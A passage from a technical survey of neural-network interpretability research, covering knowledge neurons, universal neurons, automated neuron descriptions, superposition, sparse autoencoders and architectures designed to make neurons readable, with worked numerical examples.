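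Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method had selected neurons by their effect when zeroed. Their responses to new text from the web are stronger evidence. Their average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only its subject.

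Dai and colleagues tried to change a fact by editing the outgoing weights of about four neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons in the same way.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar instead of facts. A model has to choose a determiner that agrees with the noun, as in "this horse" but "these horses". The search found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every noun they tried with "these" or "those". Switching that neuron off also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which had not been used in the search.

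If the same method finds neurons for grammar as easily as for facts, its results are weak evidence of a special store of facts. Niu and colleagues also found that the plural neuron affected the word "scattered", which often goes with plural nouns but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". They concluded that such neurons encode which words tend to occur together, and that this doesn't amount to knowledge of facts or grammar.

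Switching the neurons off also rarely changed the model's choice. In the tests of determiners, it reversed at most 5.2 per cent of choices. This is compatible with the large effects on probability, because an answer whose probability falls by 29 per cent, from 0.50 to 0.36, may still be much more likely than any alternative.

They made a related criticism of ROME, another editing method, which changes the weights of an MLP layer as a whole. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when a sentence began with "Ottawa", it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada. Someone who had really changed their mind about the capital would give the same answer both ways. This is good evidence about what ROME edits but little evidence about single neurons, because ROME doesn't select any.

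The criticism is a stronger objection to the word "knowledge" than to the idea that a single neuron can be understood. "Makes plural determiners more likely" clearly describes a neuron's effect, and the description held for words outside the original search. A neuron can have such an effect while being only one of many influences on the result.

### Searching for a chosen concept

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, reversed the usual procedure by starting with a concept and asking how few neurons could detect it. A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. Theirs could use at most $k$ neurons, so with $k = 1$ it relied on the single best one. They tested over 100 properties, from the programming language of a file to a person's occupation, in seven models from the Pythia family, the largest about 100 times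 the size of the smallest.

They graded each probe by precision, the share of its positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of true cases it finds. Suppose that a neuron responds to 30 of 100 French words and to nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.3. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.3}{1 + 0.3} \approx 0.46$$

High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than French, perhaps only French nouns. Low precision with high recall may mean that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader. The comparison text also matters, because a probe for politicians that is given only politicians' names and random words could succeed by picking a neuron that responds to any person's name.

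Gurnee and colleagues found that language models represented information differently at different depths. In early layers, many neurons responded to large numbers of unrelated phrases, and the models represented compound terms such as "social security" with combinations of these neurons. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to be devoted to broader properties of a passage, such as whether it was Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, but individual properties varied. Some gained a neuron of their own as models grew, others split into finer properties, and many showed no clear trend.

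Because the early-layer neurons were mixed, researchers had a reason to look for learned features that might separate what each neuron combined. Gurnee and colleagues claimed only that the middle-layer neurons looked monosemantic, because showing that a neuron responds to only one feature would require checking every possible kind of text.

### The same neurons in different models

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match NETtalk's units between training runs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using five GPT-2 models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They expected neurons that appear in every model to be more likely to have a clear meaning.

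For each neuron in one model, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in another model, over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match. The best of tens of thousands of candidates will look fairly good by luck, so they subtracted the best match they could get after randomly mixing the other model's neurons within each layer. They then averaged the difference over the four other models:

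$$\text{excess correlation} = \text{average of (best match} - \text{best match after mixing)}$$

If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and the mixed ones average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no particular threshold was the right one. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) met this threshold, compared with 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small.

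The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded in medical texts. Some were easier to understand by their effects, such as a neuron that made the model less likely to write a year between 1700 and 2050. The universal neurons were also inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to one particular thing. The summed inputs of the other neurons typically followed a bell curve.

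A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that more than 80 per cent of universal neurons stayed universal later in training, and that removing them made the model's predictions noticeably worse.

These shares don't measure how many neurons are interpretable. One model might have a single neuron for French where another has separate ones for French nouns and French verbs. All three would be easy to describe, but neither of the narrower neurons would match the broader one very closely. The result qualifies the old lesson from NETtalk, since some neurons recur across models, but they were a small minority in the models studied.

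### Models that describe neurons

All this work needed people to read excerpts or choose concepts in advance, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published an automated method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons, or 307,200 in total.

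GPT-4 first received excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation at each token written as a number, and wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common. It then predicted the neuron's activations on new excerpts from the description alone. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, as in Choi and colleagues' later test.

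Here is an invented example for a neuron that responds to snow and to wool, with the description "words about snow":

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10 | 10 |
| fell | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| wool | 8 | 0 |
| hat | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 3 and the predicted ones about 1.67. To get the correlation, we subtract these averages, multiply the two columns row by row and add up the products, which gives 70. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 110 and 83.3, gives

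$$r = \frac{70}{\sqrt{110 \times 83.3}} \approx 0.73$$

The description misses half of what the neuron responds to and still scores 0.73. If the sentence had been "Snow fell on the hat", the description would have scored a perfect 1. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the test excerpts include the other things the neuron responds to. It also ignores scale, so predictions that were all half the real values would still score 1.

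Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly. The method worked less well for later layers and larger models.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 wrote a bad description or made bad predictions from a good one. Bills and colleagues raised scores by having GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its descriptions, so at least some of the low scores were due to poor descriptions. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how many neurons are interpretable, a question that a 2026 re-audit of GPT-2 XL took up again.

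Descriptions with high scores also had problems. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron activated on all the text its description covered and on nothing else, and whether changing its activation changed how the model handled the concept described. According to Niu and colleagues, even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

The descriptions' failure on the causal test is less surprising than their failure on the other test. Bills and colleagues had said that their method explains correlations, not mechanisms, and a single neuron may have little influence if others carry the same information. But a description that is wrong about when a neuron activates does not do what it was written to do.

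In October 2024 Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, released descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They followed the same scheme but trained smaller models for the work. Their scores are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL, because the explained model, the excerpts and the predicting model all differ.

Having a description for every neuron also doesn't mean that every neuron has a meaning, because an explainer produces a description for any set of excerpts it receives. In BERT, people found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons. Scoring automatic descriptions of random directions would be a useful control, since it would show how much of a neuron's score comes from the neuron and how much from the way similar texts cluster together.

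## Superposition and the move to learned features, 2022–2025

By 2022 researchers had found many neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning back to the 2016 study that produced the hybrid of a dog and a bathtub. But nobody had clearly shown why training would produce such neurons.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. If they are right, most neurons in a layer with many more features than neurons have no single meaning, and closer study won't find one. This is a more serious objection to interpreting single neurons than a collection of confusing examples.

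### More features than dimensions

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues invented data in which the features are known. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

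$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network represents only the $m$ most important features, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when every feature is always active, but as features become active less often, it starts to represent more than $m$ of them by giving them directions that are not at right angles.

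The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. The network can ignore feature 2, with $W = (1, 0)$, or give the features opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that a feature is active. If the network ignores feature 2, its best option is to always output that feature's average, which gives an expected loss equal to the feature's variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$.

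When the two features have opposite directions, $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only feature 1 is active, $h$ is positive and the network rebuilds feature 1 exactly. The input to feature 2's ReLU is negative, so the ReLU correctly outputs zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, and the expected loss (with no bias) is $p^2/3$.

| Chance that a feature is active | Loss if the network ignores feature 2 | Loss with opposite directions |
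|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The two losses are equal at $p = 4/7$, where the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other instead of changing gradually. Below that value, sharing the dimension is better. Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change and found it in trained networks as well as in their calculations. Without the ReLU, representing two features in opposite directions would always give twice the loss of ignoring one, so a linear network never gains from superposition.

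### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, and two hidden dimensions, the directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, the interference between two features is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31, \qquad \cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$$

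When feature 1 is fully active and the others are off, the five sums before the ReLU are (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, but the two neighbours of feature 1 still have false readings of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove those too, but would lower the correct reading to 0.69. As a compromise, the trained networks had a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

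When features 1 and 3 are both fully active, the five outputs after the ReLU are (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0). Feature 2 has the strongest output even though it is absent, because it lies between the other two. This is the superposition catastrophe that Bowers and colleagues studied. The network tolerates it because two or more of the five features are active together on only about 2.3 per cent of inputs.

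Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the formula gives $1/(1 + 2 \times 0.095 + 2 \times 0.655) = 2/5$, so the five features together use exactly the two available dimensions.

If feature 1 lies along the first axis, the first hidden coordinate changes with all five features, by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. No short label fits that coordinate, although the layer has five directions that each represent one feature. These coordinates are not strictly neurons, because the hidden layer has no nonlinearity and so no privileged basis. However, Elhage and colleagues also showed, using the absolute value function, that small networks can compute with features in superposition. They suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations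 of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

Overlap also makes weights misleading. The weight of 0.31 between neighbouring features in the pentagon looks like a connection, but the features are unrelated in the data. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such weights a central issue for explaining a network's behaviour in general rather than on a single example.

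The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues chose training data with sparse, independent features, so the result does not prove that the MLP layers of a language model contain superposition. They said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, snow and French text. Snow produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) and French produces (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has as many neurons as features and the two directions are at right angles. This happens only because the features do not line up with the axes, and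 rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate them.

Neurons can also mix features by accident. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), showed that random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron even when there are neurons to spare, and that training then strengthens the overlap. Regularisation, such as a penalty on activity, can cause this, and so can noise in the neurons. If 100 features each start out closest to a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five of the 4,950 (100 × 99/2) pairs of features will share a neuron. Sharing does little harm if the two features never occur together, so fewer of these accidents would probably survive when the features often occur together.

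In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported another cause of polysemantic neurons, found when Anthropic tried to train networks without superposition. Some of these networks activated only one neuron at a time, but their neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The network has to predict the next token in four equally likely contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token.

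If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly in that context and has to guess among three tokens in the others. Its average loss, in the units language models train on, is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though a single neuron that is either on or off has no room for overlapping directions.

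Some neurons may be counted as having several unrelated meanings when they respond to a single word that has several senses. The neuron that Geva and colleagues found for "press", which covered both news and buttons, may be an example. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier work had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that a list of neuron labels can't show why neurons mix features. Showing that superposition is the cause requires recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons. The cause also affects what a researcher should do next. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, a better choice of axes can separate them, but under superposition, separating them all takes more axes than the layer has neurons.

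### A dictionary for a layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for a larger set of directions. It is a second network that takes a layer's activations $x$, turns them into a longer list $f$ of feature activations, and rebuilds $x$ from that list. Bricken and colleagues used these equations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

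The columns of $W_d$ are vectors of length 1 that together form the dictionary. The loss has the same two terms as Olshausen and Field's, a reconstruction error and a penalty on activity, but the inputs are a network's activations instead of patches of photographs.

If the dictionary contains the five directions of the pentagon, the autoencoder can rebuild activations that lie exactly along direction 2 from direction 2 at strength 1, or from directions 1 and 3 at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is 1 for the first option and 3.24 for the second, so it favours the first. But when features 1 and 3 are both fully active, the penalty favours the wrong answer, because direction 2 at strength 0.62 gives the same activations with a lower penalty than the true answer, whose penalty is 2. The method fails on the same coincidences as the network does, so it also relies on them being rare.

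Methods more powerful than autoencoders search separately for the best combination of features for each input. Bricken and colleagues avoided these methods partly because such a search might recover features that the network itself could not read out. The first half of an autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as able to separate features.

### Features against neurons

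They trained a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens. One neuron responded to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations from the MLP layer, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, then rated 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which, using 412 samples drawn from the whole range of activation. The scores, out of 14, reflected his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the effect on the output.

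The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. These scores come from a single rater on the research team, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A second test gave a smaller gap in the same direction. Claude was given a description of what activates a feature or neuron and judged whether that feature or neuron makes a particular token more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

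The result is stronger evidence about the neurons in this layer than about neurons in general. If superposition comes from crowding many features into few neurons, one would expect to find the least readable neurons in a layer like this one, which has only 512 neurons and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

Bricken and colleagues checked whether their autoencoder had merely picked out the few neurons that were already interpretable. They did this for several features, including one for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the data but 81 per cent of those that activate the feature, and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only in one of them. The feature's direction gives sizeable weights to 27 neurons, and its three largest weights are all negative. The neuron that best matched the feature's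 activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part.

The network also used the feature. Subtracting it made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters, even though the autoencoder was not trained on the network's output. Examining only the 512 neurons would have revealed nothing specific to Arabic. This is strong evidence that some clear features are not neurons.

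Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, trained an autoencoder on a similar model and measured how many neurons it took to explain each feature. One neuron was enough to explain 4 per cent of the features well, and another 4 per cent took between two and ten. The other 92 per cent were spread over many neurons. He also found signs that the neuron axes were still privileged, meaning that the directions of the features were not independent of them. Later studies compared neurons with transcoders, which are trained to replace an MLP layer rather than copy its activations.

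Neurons have one clear advantage over features, because their contributions add up to exactly the MLP layer's output, which features only approximate. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with a reconstruction from the 4,096 features, the network kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. They warned that this figure probably made the reconstruction look better than it was, because a much smaller MLP layer can achieve about as much.

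### Which features are the real ones

The features an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary, which the researcher chooses. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 they found three: one responded more to letters, another more to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes plain text. With 16,384 they found many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

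Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of the features a large one shows in detail, and that there may be no correct number of features. The third base64 feature is a good argument for this view, because nobody had thought to look for such a thing. But the view also weakens the claim that a dictionary lists the units the network itself uses. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces splitting to features that often occur together and argues that it can happen even in small dictionaries.

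The penalty on activity can also distort features. Suppose a network has one direction for "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for "snake". On the word "snake" both are active at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single dictionary item that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activations at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The autoencoder therefore reduces its penalty by leaving "begins with S" off for that word. David Chanin and colleagues called this absorption in 2024. It is a serious problem for anyone using labels, because the general feature matches its label on nearly every example but fails on an obvious one. The Arabic feature has similar-looking gaps. It stayed off on several instances of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature was active on exactly those instances.

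Repeating the analysis doesn't split neurons, because the architecture fixes their number. A gap in a neuron's responses likewise comes from the network, not from a penalty the researcher chose. A milder form of splitting does occur between networks. Gurnee and colleagues had found that some properties represented by one neuron in a small model were divided into finer properties in a larger model.

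Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their transformer from different starting weights, then matched each feature in one copy's dictionary to the feature in the other's with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons matched the same way, so features carried over between networks better than neurons did, though still imperfectly.

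In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that even autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This is harder to accept than a difference between two networks, because if a dictionary listed what one network contains, making the list twice should give the same result. Neurons don't have this problem as long as the network stays the same. But they vary more than features do when the network is retrained, as the 0.46 indicates. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already found such variation in NETtalk's neurons.

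### Features of a random network

A description may fit a feature well because text itself is repetitive, whatever the network has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries in each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled network. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Single-token features are very easy to describe, and in the automated test of descriptions, the scrambled network's features had a higher median score than the trained network's. The trained network's features scored higher only when the researchers excluded single-token features.

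Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, then trained autoencoders on both versions. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then judged, from the description alone, whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

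In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random models score well because they still turn the same token into a consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can give common tokens their own dictionary items.

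The features differed in later layers, where those of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those of the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues object to using a high average score as proof that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

This objection applies equally to neurons. Anyone who counts how many neurons have high-scoring descriptions needs to know what the same procedure gives for an untrained network. Le and colleagues made such a comparison for their face neuron in 2011. Most scores for automatic descriptions of neurons in language models came without one.

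### Features against simple classifiers

If dictionary features are the concepts a model uses, they should be good inputs for a classifier, particularly when training data is scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Their main results came from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model. They compared classifiers that used up to 128 features, chosen because they differed most between the two answers, with classifiers that applied standard methods such as logistic regression to the model's raw activations.

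They imagined someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever works best on a validation set. If SAE features contain extra information, adding SAE classifiers to the list should help this person. With plenty of data, the SAE classifier was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding it brought no meaningful gain with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. When some training labels were wrong, the SAE classifier did no better than plain logistic regression.

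A feature's label can suggest a general concept when the feature responds only to particular English words. One feature, labeled as representing mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

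An earlier Anthropic report had found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this advantage when they let the SAE classifiers use every token of a text but limited the other classifiers to the last token. The SAE classifiers won on 19.6 per cent of a sample of 60 tasks under those conditions, but on only 8.7 per cent when the other classifiers could also use every token.

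These are fair tests of whether SAEs help classify text, but not of whether they help explain a network. A classifier that uses a whole layer can exploit information without showing how the network encodes it. Kantamneni and colleagues describe their result as one data point about the usefulness of SAEs, not a case against the whole approach.

The methods that did best used all the coordinates of the residual stream, so the result doesn't favour single neurons. A single neuron would usually do worse than these methods. Even the sentiment neuron, about as good an example as anyone has found, was a weaker classifier than all the units of its network together. Comparisons between neurons and SAE features on a practical task were rarer. In one from 2024, cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, Chaudhary and Geiger tested how well each could separate different facts about geography in GPT-2 small,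 and the neurons did better.

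## Networks trained so that their neurons can be read, 2022–2026

Sparse autoencoders help researchers find clearer axes in a trained network without changing it. Some researchers instead changed the network before training so that its own neurons would be easier to read. Towell and Shavlik had done something similar in the 1990s by building networks from experts' rules. The newer designs let training determine the features but discourage spreading them over many neurons. If superposition helps a network predict, as the toy models suggest, preventing it should make the network's predictions worse.

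### Neurons that compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the MLP's activation function. Transformers often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to $x$ times a logistic function of $1.7x$ and acts on each neuron separately. They replaced the logistic function with softmax:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Each neuron's activation now depends on all the others in its layer, and large sums suppress small ones. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and a feature can use either one neuron at strength 4 or four neurons at strength 2. The two lists have the same length as vectors, but SoLU treats them very differently:

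| Feature uses | Sums | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 4, then seven 0s | 3.5, then seven 0s | 2.6, then seven −0.4s |
| Four neurons | four 2s, four 0s | four 0.44s, four 0s | four 1s, four −1s |

SoLU keeps 89 per cent of the length of the first list, in which one neuron carries the feature, but only 22 per cent of the second, in which several neurons share it. This creates an incentive during training to give a feature its own neuron.

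With SoLU alone, models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that adding LayerNorm, which subtracts a list's average and divides by its spread, removed this disadvantage. Models of up to 64 layers then matched ordinary ones to within about 5 per cent in effective size. This may have worked because LayerNorm gives both lists the same length again, as the last column of the table shows, so a feature spread over four neurons regains the size that SoLU had taken away.

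To test whether the neurons were easier to read, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on the text that activated a neuron most, and called the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons were rated interpretable, compared with about 35 per cent of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42 and 33 per cent, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU was not responsible for the whole gain.

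The clearest gains were in the early layers, where the researchers had previously understood almost nothing. They found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which responded to the English word.

They also found signs that other features were still present but hidden. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description, using the neuron's values before and after LayerNorm. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the description after LayerNorm, as one would expect if features spread over many neurons were passing through as small activations. He knew the hypothesis when he sorted the examples, but the difference was large. This result also fits the drop in performance, which appeared when SoLU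 suppressed such features and disappeared when LayerNorm enlarged them again. Elhage and colleagues took this as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

They later became more pessimistic about their ratings, because the raters saw only strong activations. This limitation matters more for SoLU than for an ordinary network, since SoLU pushes features that don't line up with neurons into the weak activations.

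### Cutting most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until the sparsest models had about 1 weight in 1,000 left. Hinton's weight decay had also made a network easier to read by shrinking useless weights, but here the number of connections has a fixed limit, so spreading a concept over several neurons uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere.

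The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a set level, removing other parts of the network by fixing them at their average activation. The circuits found in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ones with few or no zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

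The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and its first step uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is positive on either kind of opening mark, and the other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. When the string has to close, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

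This reading of neurons in a language model is about as complete as it could be, but it covers only one task. The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Across the full range of training text, some parts of the circuit responded to only one thing and others to more than one.

Another circuit provides a better test of understanding, although its main parts are attention channels, not neurons. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that it does. Predicting a new error is much harder to do by luck than fitting examples already seen. Dense models of similar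 ability misjudged long nested lists in the same way.

The three circuits read by hand were chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs, though less than in dense models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and gain little from zeros scattered among them. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones, so they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to write a single quotation mark after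 a double one. This suggests that a readable model could help explain an unreadable one, but they tried the method on only two tasks.

Later work extended interpretation from neurons to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

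Another design, which takes less compute to train, adds a wide layer before each MLP and lets only a few of that layer's items be active at once. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* that training it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability with 1.3 billion weights. The readable units are the items in the added layer, so the MLP's own neurons may be as mixed as before.

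### Neurons inside experts

Many large language models already have a kind of sparsity that their designers chose for efficiency. In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks, called experts, replace the single MLP in a layer. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. OLMoE, an open model, has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token. Each expert has 1,024 neurons.

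Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six such models with six dense ones. They used Gurnee and colleagues' $k$-neuron probes, with $k$ from 1 to 64, to test for 58 concepts, including parts of speech, features of computer code and parts of mathematical formulas. For each concept, they started with 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept, and kept the best result from any layer or expert.

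In the mixture-of-experts models, a probe on a single neuron often did nearly as well as one on the best larger group. Probes on the dense models usually needed more neurons, and the gap between the two kinds of model was widest when probes used one neuron ($k = 1$). OLMoE beat a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many weights per token. Neurons were also easier to read in models that ran a smaller share of their experts for each token. Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128.

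The comparison favours the experts in at least two ways. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so the best result comes from 1,024 candidates, while the dense model has only 32 layers to choose from. A probe for an expert also considers only the tokens that the router sent there. If 95 per cent of those tokens were examples of the concept, a probe that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of

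$$\frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 1}{0.95 + 1} \approx 0.97$$

The router may therefore account for some of the apparent clarity. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that it acts as a first, coarse filter, and they don't claim that experts are free of superposition. Their result still suggests that it is useful to describe a neuron by how it responds to the tokens its expert receives. If it responds to closing brackets among those tokens, it has a clear meaning in practice, even if it would respond to other things in tokens the router sends elsewhere.

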